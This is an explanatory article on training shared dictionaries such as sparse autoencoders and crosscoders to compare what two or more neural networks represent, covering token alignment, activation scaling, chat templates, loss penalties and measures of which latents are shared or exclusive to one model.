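# Training a shared latent space to compare two neural networks

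## Comparing two networks through a shared set of features

Training a shared latent space is a method for comparing what two or more neural networks have learned. A researcher runs the networks on the same inputs, records the numbers each one computes internally, and trains another, much simpler model to represent both sets of numbers as activity on a single list of features. If this works, each feature stands for the same property of the input in both networks, and the researcher can see which features both networks use and which only one uses. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Most of the published work applies it to language models and image models.

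### Activations and their coordinates

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one vector per token at every layer. That vector is the network's activation at that layer and position. It has 512 entries in Pythia-70m, a small open language model that researchers often use for experiments. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and researchers usually record a transformer's activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

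Even if entry 7 of this vector is large in network A whenever the text is Korean, entry 7 in network B may represent something unrelated. One cause is that units can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that every trained network therefore has many equivalents that differ only in the order of their units. Nothing makes two training runs settle on the same order.

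Mixing the coordinates does more damage. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes applying a random linear transformation $M$ to a vector inside a network and its inverse $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow. The two cancel, so the outputs stay the same, but every coordinate of the vector is now a blend of the old ones.

This freedom is lost where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and single units there often respond to something recognisable. The residual stream has no such function, so in theory its coordinates should carry no more meaning than randomly chosen directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reported that some coordinates do stand out in trained transformers, and provisionally attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate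 separately. But finding such a coordinate in network A does not show which coordinate, if any, corresponds to it in network B. If the two networks have vectors of different lengths, a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison is impossible.

### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A comparison therefore needs a unit other than the coordinate. The usual candidate is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Korean or the current word being a surname. The working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman"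 gives a result close to the vector for "queen". In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues treat the assumption as well supported but not trivial, and they decline to settle on one definition of a feature.

A vector with 512 entries has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, yet a network may represent far more features than that. The toy models are tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present all the time, the networks learned to keep only the two most important. When each feature was present only rarely, they kept more than two, along directions that were no longer at right angles. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It makes one active feature look like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function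 can filter out small false signals.

Experiments on toy networks prove that superposition can happen, but they don't establish how much of it a large language model contains. Superposition could explain why some neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

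The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. Bricken and colleagues used it on that network, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, gave a similar account of the problem it is meant to solve. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $f(x)$, a list of numbers with one entry per latent, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

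$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each latent is either silent or active to some positive degree. $W_e$ is a matrix of trained weights, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are trained offsets. The decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction, and the full set of latents with their decoder vectors is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of this to make the following loss small:

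$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error. The second term is an L1 penalty on the total activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

A small case shows what the penalty does. Take activations with two entries, and three latents with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two different codes rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) perfectly:

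- Code (0, 0, 2) gives 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), with a penalty of 2λ.
- Code (1.2, 1.6, 0) gives 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6), with a penalty of 2.8λ.

Both codes have the same reconstruction error, but the penalty is lower for the one with a single active latent. If that latent is active mostly on Korean text, a researcher can read the activation as "Korean, strength 2". The decoder vectors all have length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the vectors longer and the code's values smaller.

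Many later SAEs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity directly. TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch. An SAE's dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

### Two dictionaries that do not line up

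If one SAE is trained on network A and another on network B, latent 7 in the first dictionary has no relation to latent 7 in the second, because the order of latents is as arbitrary as the order of units. The dictionaries also differ in content, even when A and B are the same network, so reordering the latents is not enough to match them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical activations in identical order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, choosing the matching with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least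 0.7 in each. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% were shared. Adding more runs reduced the number of unmatched latents slowly. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's latents still had no partner in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had sensible interpretations, so a single run misses features that a researcher would want to see.

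SAEs from different runs agree more when latents are weighted by importance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated for each latent the chance that a similar one appears in another run. The average was about 0.75, with most latents recurring in either nearly every run or almost none. Their dictionaries were smaller (16,384 latents) and they compared only decoder vectors, which probably explains part of the difference from the earlier figures; Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Removing the unstable latents hardly hurt reconstruction. Together, the unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space from run to run, so the SAEs seem to divide it differently.

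This makes it difficult to compare two networks. A latent that appears in A's dictionary but not in B's may reflect a real difference between the networks, or it may be an accident of SAE training. One pair of separate dictionaries is not enough to tell which.

A researcher also can't simply train an SAE on A and reuse it on B. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried this on nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds, measuring the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The SAEs scored below 0 when applied to another copy. One rotation of the coordinates, fitted on a single batch of activations, brought the score back to within 0.025 of what an SAE achieved on its own network, so the content was there but in different coordinates. These are very small networks with the same architecture,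 which is the easy case. McCann also reports that 98% of decoder vectors had a match across copies, at the lenient threshold of 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with a near-random rotation, which ought to scramble the decoder vectors too.

Joint training removes the need to pair anything off afterwards. Both networks process the same input, and a single code $f$ has to rebuild both activations, each through its own decoder vectors:

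$$\hat{x}_A = b_A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = b_B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

Latent 7 now has one level of activity and two decoder vectors, one in A's coordinates and one in B's. The vectors may point in unrelated directions and have different lengths. The latent counts as the same in both networks because it is active on the same inputs. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) contrast this criterion with older work that required the same direction. The two networks share one list of latents within a joint training run, though a second run may well produce a different list. The training set-up imposes this shared numbering, so the fact that both networks have a latent 7 is not by itself evidence that both represent the property it stands for.

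### Three aims that pull apart

People train shared dictionaries for three reasons, and a design that serves one can spoil another.

Model diffing looks for differences between two models. Programmers use a diff to review only the lines that changed in a large program, and Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) proposes that safety audits likewise focus on what is new in a model. The auditor looks for exclusive latents, which help reconstruct only one of the networks. Ordinary joint training makes these harder to find because it tends to match features that have no real counterpart. Anthropic compares this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides the fact that English has no word for it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses the problem by reserving some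 latents for each network. The method is only a screening tool, since one comparison can turn up thousands of exclusive latents, of which a few may matter.

Other researchers want the features that the networks share, mainly to save labour. A latent is of little use until someone, or more often another language model, has examined the inputs that activate it and written a description. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that researchers currently repeat this work for every model, and that a single public collection of SAEs can contain millions of latents that need descriptions. With a shared dictionary, each description has to be written only once. For this purpose, a latent exclusive to one network wastes space in the dictionary. The encoder also has to work when only one of the networks is running, which isn't a requirement for a diffing tool.

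*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trains one SAE on activations from four language models, after mapping them into a common space. The SAE is not given the model each activation came from. Each input activates 32 latents. For matched inputs in two different models, the overlap between the two active sets (latents in both, divided by latents in either) was between 0.591 and 0.614, or about 24 shared latents out of 32. Pairs that included OLMo, a model added only after the SAE was finished, overlapped no less. A label written for a latent in one model would therefore apply in another most of the time.

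The third aim is to transfer a label or a steering direction from one network to the other. Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour. With a shared dictionary, if adding $d_7^A$ makes network A more formal, adding $d_7^B$ should do the same for network B. This requires the latent to have the same effect in both networks, which being active on the same inputs does not guarantee. Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained from different seeds and found that latents with matching activity often differed in their effect on the scores of possible next tokens. Most of these differences concerned implausible tokens, and a measure weighted by the tokens that actually came next agreed well with activity. In deeper networks the link between a direction and the output is much less direct. McCann found that steering vectors transferred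 cleanly between networks that shared frozen output weights, but had inverted effects in the Pythia copies, which share none.

### How the idea developed

Researchers compared whole representations long before they compared features. Most early methods give a single score for how similar two layers are. From 2015, other researchers tried stitching, which feeds the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another through a trained map. Neither approach identifies which properties the networks have in common.

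In 2015, Li and colleagues tested whether individual units match across networks. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starts, all reaching between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy, and looked for the most correlated unit in another network for each unit. The best correlation was close to 1 for some first-layer units but only about 0.3 for others. Groups of units often covered the same small subspace in both networks but divided it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAE latents in 2026.

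The idea of diffing came from safety research. Lindsey and colleagues trace it to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, the interpretability group around Chris Olah. An early account, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, lists it among the team's research directions. The proposal lacked a good unit to compare, and neurons were a poor one. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers and found a median correlation of 0.46 between a neuron and its closest counterpart in the other model, against 0.72 for SAE latents.

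Joint training followed within about a year. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that computes one code from several layers or several networks at once, in a note they asked readers to treat as preliminary. They built it to follow features through the layers of a single model, then tried it on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2025), Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues trained a common dictionary for three image models that had been trained by quite different methods. They wanted to find concepts the models shared and to avoid having to match separate dictionaries afterwards.

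Comparing language models from different families took longer, partly because each family splits text into tokens differently. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* made the first crosscoder comparison across architectures in February 2026, looking for differences between models. By September, Ognev and colleagues had trained a single dictionary on four language models from four families, each with about a billion parameters. It achieved 96.6% of the explained variance of SAEs dedicated to each model.

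## Collecting matched activations from both networks

Joint training needs pairs of activations, one from each network, computed on the same input. With image models, both networks get the same picture. Text takes more care because a language model's activation at a token depends on all the text up to and including that token, and on nothing after it. Two activations therefore match when both networks have processed exactly the same text up to the same character. The training program treats any two vectors it receives together as a pair, so a mismatch makes the dictionary worse or misleading without causing an error message.

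A model and its fine-tuned version usually split text into the same tokens, so a researcher can pair their activations position by position. The researcher still has to choose a layer, a scale and a body of text.

### Which layer to read

Most studies read the residual stream at one layer near the middle of each network. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26, where they expected to find the richest representations. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares versions of a model saved at different points in training, also uses a middle layer. If the networks have different numbers of layers, researchers pair layers at roughly the same relative depth. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* pairs layer 12 of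 OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B.

The middle layer is a convention, and there is little evidence that it is the best choice. Ognev and colleagues read their four models at about 85% of depth, a setting they say they chose once and did not tune. In a smaller, earlier version of the experiment, they tried both depths. When they reconstructed one network's activations from another network's code, the average FVE was 0.652 at half depth and 0.602 at 85%. Reconstruction of each network from its own code hardly changed, at about 94% of what a dedicated SAE achieved, so depth seems to have affected translation between the networks more than the description of each one. The gain from half depth is modest, though, and they did not test whether it holds at a larger scale. At 85% depth, the cross-network FVE later rose to 0.749 with five times the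 data, longer training and half as many active latents, but they did not repeat the half-depth run under those conditions.

A bad choice of layers would produce false differences between the networks. Suppose network A represents sarcasm by its middle layer, while network B does so only four layers later. A crosscoder trained on the two middle layers would contain a sarcasm latent exclusive to A, even though both networks represent it. Repeating the training with later layers of B would reveal the mistake. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) avoids depending on a single pair of layers by fitting maps between many layers of each model.

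### Lining up the tokens

Models from different families have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. "1989" may be one token in one model and two in another. The matching algorithm in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* goes through both token streams together:

1. Skip special tokens and tokens that contain only whitespace.
2. Compare the text of the next token in each stream. If the two are the same, store both activations and move on.
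3. If they differ, add a token to whichever window has the shorter text, and compare again. Repeat until the windows contain the same text.
4. Store the activation at the last token of each window, then continue from there.

Network A might split the phrase "unhappy since 1989" into "un", "happy", "since" and "1989", while network B splits it into "unhappy", "since", "198" and "9".

| A's window | B's window | Outcome |
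|---|---|---|
| un | unhappy | No match; A's text is shorter, so A's window grows |
| un + happy | unhappy | Match; store A at "happy" and B at "unhappy" |
| since | since | Match; store both |
| 1989 | 198 | No match; B's text is shorter, so B's window grows |
| 1989 | 198 + 9 | Match; store A at "1989" and B at "9" |

Four tokens in each network give three pairs. The activations at A's "un" and B's "198" have no counterpart, and the algorithm drops them.

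Pairing by position would have matched A's "happy" with B's "since", and A's "since" with B's "198". A dictionary trained on such pairs could learn shared latents only for properties that stay the same across neighbouring tokens, such as the language or the topic. Latents for particular words would be exclusive to one network or would not form. If nearly all the shared latents in a trained dictionary concern broad topics, the token alignment is the first thing to check.

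The algorithm keeps the last token because a transformer can carry information forward from earlier tokens, so the activation there may reflect the whole window. The paper presents this as a hope and does not test it separately. Some mismatch remains even after a correct match. B's activation at "9" may contain a feature for single digits that A's activation at "1989" would lack. The resulting latent would be exclusive to B, but it would reflect the tokenizers rather than a difference relevant to a safety audit.

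The algorithm rarely fails on mostly English text. In a test on 1,000 samples, it aligned 992 between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 991 between GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model. Most failures were chats, often with curly quotation marks, emoji or box-drawing characters. When the algorithm finds no match, it keeps the pairs it already has and drops the rest of the text.

Ognev and colleagues extended the method to four models, closing the windows only when all four contained the same text. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing, and abandoned a stretch of text if a window exceeded 16 tokens, which happened in 9 of 11,505 stretches. For 93% of windows, one token from each model was enough, and the stored positions made up 91% to 93% of each model's tokens. Seven of the nine failures involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, where some tokenizers split a single character into several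 tokens that are unreadable on their own. The other two involved long strings of digits. These losses are tiny in an English corpus but could be large in a Khmer one, and the dictionary would then lack latents for the dropped text.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* samples places in the text instead of using windows, and keeps those where a token ends in every tokenizer. Of the places where a token ended in all of four tokenizers, more than 99.8% were also token ends in a fifth. Sampling is simpler when a study needs only some of the positions, whereas the window method collects every usable position in order.

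### Putting the activations on one scale

Networks differ greatly in the size of their activations. Among the four models that Ognev and colleagues used, the median length of an activation vector varies by three orders of magnitude. Even much smaller differences distort a squared-error loss.

Suppose A's activations have length 10 and B's have length 100, and a crosscoder rebuilds each with an error of 10% of its length. The errors have lengths 1 and 10, so their squares add 1 and 100 to the loss, and B accounts for 99% of it. Reducing B's error from 10% to 9% lowers the loss by 19, while rebuilding A perfectly lowers it by only 1, so training will use nearly all the latents for B.

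To prevent this, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* multiplies all of a network's activations by one constant, chosen so that their median length becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_A + d_B}{2}}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the numbers of entries in the two networks' vectors. For Llama and Qwen, which both have 4,096 entries, the target is 64. In the example, this means multiplying A's activations by 6.4 and B's by 0.64. An error of 10% then adds about 41 to the loss in either network.

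A single constant does not correct for outliers within one network. Some of Qwen's activations, especially at the first token of a text, are up to ten times the median length. At the same relative error, an activation ten times the median length adds as much to the loss as a hundred of median length. The paper therefore excludes from the loss any vector more than twice as long as the batch median. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another remedy, removing chosen components from the decoder after every training step so that the dictionary cannot use latents to represent them.

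Other studies normalise more heavily. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* subtracts a mean from each layer's activations and divides by a standard deviation. *One Adapter Pair per Model* does this for each entry separately and then whitens the result, which gives all directions in activation space nearly equal variance. Whitening stops a few directions from dominating the loss, but it also amplifies directions that barely vary and may be mostly noise. That paper limits the amplification with a regularisation term.

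Balancing the loss is not always enough, because scale can also affect which latents become active. Ognev and colleagues select the active latents by summing the codes of four networks. Their loss already divides each error by the squared length of the activation, yet Gemma 3 alone supplied 93% of the summed code. The shared model reached 96% of the explained variance of a dedicated SAE on Gemma 3, but only 90% to 92% on the other three networks. Rescaling the inputs reduced the imbalance, but one network still supplied 40% of the sum and another only 7%. Normalising each network's code before summing brought all four shares to about 25%. The training loss did not reveal the imbalance, so a researcher has to check each network separately.

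A scale error can also make shared latents look exclusive to one network. A common test divides the length of a latent's decoder vector in one network by the sum of its lengths in both. If B's activations are ten times longer, a latent that is equally important to both networks may have decoder vectors of lengths 1 and 10. The ratio for A is then 1/11, or about 0.09, so the latent looks exclusive to B. Minder and colleagues saw a mild version of this, in which the chat model's activations were larger than the base model's and shifted the whole distribution of decoder lengths towards the chat model. Rescaling would remove the shift, but it would also hide that fine-tuning had made the activations larger.

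### Choosing the text

A crosscoder can only learn latents for properties that occur in its training text. If the text contains no harmful requests, the crosscoder will not find that one model refuses them and the other complies. The missing latent is easy to mistake for agreement between the models.

For this reason, comparisons involving chat models usually mix web pages with conversations. The conversations come mainly from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million exchanges between users and various chatbots.

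| Networks | Text | Token positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat (Minder and colleagues) | Half web, half chat | 200 million |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat (an earlier open-source crosscoder) | Half general text, half chat | 400 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*) | Half web, half chat | 100 million |
| Four base models of about 1B parameters (Ognev and colleagues) | Educational web pages | 4 million |

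The number of training examples processed differs less than the dataset sizes do, because training can reuse the same data. Ognev and colleagues made 62 passes over their training positions, or about 240 million examples, while the Llama–Qwen run used about 205 million. Repetition adds no new examples of rare features, though. A property that occurs once in a million tokens appears about four times in the smallest of these datasets and about a hundred times in the Llama–Qwen data.

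Storage and computing time are two reasons not to collect more activations. At two bytes per number, 100 million pairs of 4,096-entry vectors take up about 1.6 terabytes, and that covers only one layer of each network. Collecting the activations for one pair of models took about 24 hours on three H100 graphics processors.

Studying a narrowly fine-tuned model calls for text from the domain it was tuned on. For a medical version of Gemma, Minder and colleagues combined 50 million tokens of chat with 39 million of medical text. For a model trained further on reasoning, they used equal amounts of chat and written-out reasoning. They also point out that the LMSYS conversations have a weakness, since Gemma did not write the replies. Activations collected there show how the model processes another chatbot's answer, which may differ from how it produces its own.

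A dictionary may also learn patterns specific to its training corpus. To check for this, Ognev and colleagues tested their dictionary on Wikipedia, which they had not used in training, and the agreement between networks hardly changed. Both corpora are in English, so the check does not cover other languages.

### Handling chat templates

Chat models receive conversations in a fixed template, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A base model has had little or no training on these tokens, so its activations may be abnormal both at the tokens and in the text that follows. The crosscoder could then learn latents that reflect these abnormal activations, and a researcher might mistake them for concepts that chat training introduced.

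The earlier open-source crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B was trained on conversations in a simplified format, because its developers found that the official template often broke the base model. They gave both models the same text, though they were unsure whether this was principled. They decided against using the official template for the chat model only, because the two models would then have had different text before each position. They also left out the marker at the start of every text, where activations tend to be unusually long. The crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens.

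Leaving out the template can cause a crosscoder to miss latents specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues kept Gemma's template for both models, and 40% of the latents that their BatchTopK crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone were active mainly on template tokens. They also trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty, as the earlier developers had done. In this crosscoder, 3,176 of 73,728 latents (4.3%) were chat-only, compared with 265 of 16,384 (1.6%) in the earlier one. They suggest that the earlier crosscoder may have found fewer because it lacked the template and had a smaller dictionary. The two crosscoders also differed in their training data, and both counts include latents that the base model also uses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the template.

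Llama 3's template tokens have very different embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), so several markers were replaced with ordinary tokens, such as line breaks and hash signs. These still mark the boundary between turns without giving the base model unfamiliar tokens, but the chat model no longer gets the exact format it was trained on.

The window algorithm avoids the question by skipping special tokens. Both models still process them, but the training data excludes the activations at those positions. A feature active only on special tokens would be absent from the dictionary, even if it controlled how the chat model began its reply.

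## How a crosscoder computes one code from two networks

Each training example is a pair of vectors, $x^A$ from network A and $x^B$ from network B, for the same stretch of text. Most crosscoders keep the encoder and decoder from the original design by Lindsey and colleagues and change only how they make the code sparse.

### Encoding the pair

The encoder has one weight matrix per network, and each matrix has one row per latent. Latent $i$ therefore has two encoder vectors, $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$. The crosscoder takes the dot product of each vector with the activation from its own network, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It then adds the two numbers and a trained offset $b_i$, and applies ReLU to the total:

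$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(e_i^A \cdot x^A + e_i^B \cdot x^B + b_i\big)$$

The total inside the brackets is the latent's pre-activation. The crosscoder adds the two networks' contributions before applying the ReLU, so moderate positive contributions from both can activate a latent that neither would activate alone. A strongly negative contribution from one network can also keep the latent at zero. Each latent ends up with a single number, which doesn't show how much each network contributed.

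The two activations can have different numbers of entries. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 per vector and the DeepSeek model has 4,096. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* encodes both into the same 131,072 latents. The two matrices need to match only in their number of rows.

Some crosscoders average the two contributions. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, define the pre-activations as

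$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B\big)$$

and apply BatchTopK to them. Halving every pre-activation leaves their ranking unchanged, and encoder weights twice as large would cancel the halving, so a crosscoder that averages can represent the same things as one that adds.

### Rebuilding both activations

The decoder multiplies each latent's two decoder vectors, one per network, by the same activity $f_i$. For each network, it then sums the scaled vectors and adds a trained offset to produce the reconstruction, $\hat{x}^A$ or $\hat{x}^B$.

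Suppose A's activation is (2, 1) and B's is (0, 2). A crosscoder with two latents and no offsets could have these weights:

| | Encoder vector, A | Encoder vector, B | Decoder vector, A | Decoder vector, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Latent 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Latent 1 gets 0.5 × 2 = 1 from A and 0.5 × 2 = 1 from B, so its activity is 2. Latent 2 gets 1 from A and nothing from B, so its activity is 1. The reconstructions are

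$$\hat{x}^A = 2 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0, 1) = (2, 1)$$

$$\hat{x}^B = 2 \times (0, 1) + 1 \times (0, 0) = (0, 2)$$

Both reconstructions are exact. Deleting latent 1 would damage both, but deleting latent 2 would damage only A's. Latent 1 is shared even though its two decoder vectors lie along different axes.

### Measuring how far a latent is shared

A real dictionary has far too many latents to delete one at a time, so researchers usually rely on the ratio of decoder lengths that a scale error can distort. Its name is the relative decoder norm ("norm" is the mathematical word for length), and for latent $i$ in network A it equals

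$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

Latent 1 has two decoder vectors of length 1, so its relative decoder norm is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and it counts as shared. Latent 2 has a value of 1/(1 + 0) = 1, so it counts as exclusive to A. The measure does not depend on how active a latent is. For example, doubling both decoder vectors and halving the activity leaves the ratio unchanged.

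Researchers differ on where "shared" stops, and even on the formula. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, call a latent exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the two lengths by the longer one, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert - \lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert,\, \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)}\right)$$

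The formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1, but not in between. If the decoder vectors have lengths 1 and 0.1, the first formula gives 0.91 and the second gives 0.95. Minder and colleagues set their cut-offs at 0.9 and 0.1, so they would count this latent as exclusive to A, while Mishra-Sharma and colleagues would not. A cut-off of 0.9 on the second formula corresponds to 0.83 on the first. Counts of exclusive latents from different studies are therefore not comparable without a conversion.

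### The loss and its penalty

Training makes the following loss small, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

The crosscoder's penalty multiplies each latent's activity by its decoder lengths. An SAE's L1 penalty doesn't need this factor because the SAE's decoder vectors all have length 1. A crosscoder's decoder lengths have to vary because they show which network uses a latent. Without the multiplication, training could lower the penalty by making the decoder vectors longer and the activities smaller.

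In the example, both errors are zero. Latent 1 adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty and latent 2 adds 1 × (1 + 0) = 1, so the penalty is 5, or 5λ after multiplying by its weight λ.

Adding the two lengths is not the only option. The encoder and decoder do exactly what an ordinary SAE would do if a researcher joined the two activations end to end and trained it on the longer vector. As Minder and colleagues point out, the two methods differ only in the penalty. The SAE would treat latent 1's decoder vectors as one stacked vector, (1, 0, 0, 1), of length √2. Its penalty would be

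$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \sqrt{\lVert d_i^A \rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^B \rVert^2}$$

The choice affects whether a shared latent incurs a lower penalty than separate exclusive latents. Suppose two exclusive latents replace latent 1. One has decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 0), the other has (0, 0) and (0, 1), and both have an activity of 2. Together they produce exactly the same reconstruction as latent 1.

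| | Summed lengths | Stacked length |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 | 2 × √(1² + 1²) ≈ 2.83 |
| Two exclusive latents | 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 |

The shared latent adds the same penalty as the exclusive pair when the penalty uses summed lengths, but almost 30% less when it uses the stacked length. With the stacked length, training could therefore lower the penalty by merging latents that tend to be active together, even if they stand for different properties in the two networks.

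The penalties also affect short decoder vectors differently. If a latent's decoder vector has length 1 in A and 0.1 in B, deleting B's vector lowers the summed penalty by 0.1 per unit of activity, but lowers the stacked penalty by only √1.01 − 1, or about 0.005. If the short vector barely improves B's reconstruction, the summed penalty will usually push it to zero, while the stacked penalty will tend to leave it in place.

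This fits what Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report: summed lengths produce exclusive latents and a stacked length does not. They say that summing encourages exclusivity, but the table suggests that it only removes the lighter penalty on shared latents, so that a shared latent and an exclusive pair are penalised equally. The size of the dictionary still favours sharing, because a shared latent takes up one place and an exclusive pair takes up two.

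Lindsey and colleagues used summed lengths in all their experiments. This helps reveal exclusive latents and makes the loss comparable with the combined loss of separate SAEs, whose penalty in the table would also be 4. They recommend the stacked version when neither benefit matters, because it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. It could suit someone who only wants a shared set of latents for two networks.

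Summing the lengths also has a weakness, because when one shared latent and a pair of exclusive latents incur the same penalty, the penalty doesn't steer training toward the shared one. Minder and colleagues later found that this penalty makes many latents look exclusive to one network when both networks represent the property.

### Replacing the penalty with a limit

Most crosscoders since 2025 have used BatchTopK instead of the penalty, and the decoder lengths then serve to rank the latents. Minder and colleagues give each latent a score on each input,

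$$v_i = f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

which is the amount it would have added to the summed penalty. In a batch of $n$ inputs, the $nk$ highest scores survive and all other activities become zero.

In the example, latent 1 scores 4 and latent 2 scores 1. If $k$ is 1 and the batch contains only this input, BatchTopK keeps only latent 1. B's reconstruction is still perfect, but A's becomes (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the batch has a second input on which every latent scores below 1, BatchTopK keeps both latents for the first input, and its reconstructions don't change. BatchTopK can therefore use more latents for complicated inputs than for simple ones.

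With this rule, a latent's activity on one text depends on which other texts are in the batch. To avoid this after training, Minder and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold equal to the lowest surviving score, averaged over many batches. They also tried ranking by the stacked length but found no more latents genuinely specific to the chat model. The choice between the two lengths probably matters less here because no penalty acts on the decoder vectors during training.

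Training without a penalty also does little to shrink a short decoder vector all the way to zero. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports that vectors of exactly zero length practically never occur in a standard crosscoder, so a latent called "exclusive" to one network is one at the far end of a continuous range. Among the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama in its Llama–Qwen crosscoder, the average relative decoder norm was 0.89, so the vector in Qwen was typically about an eighth as long as the one in Llama. The 500 that leaned most towards Qwen averaged 0.17, so the vector in Llama was typically about a fifth as long as the one in Qwen.

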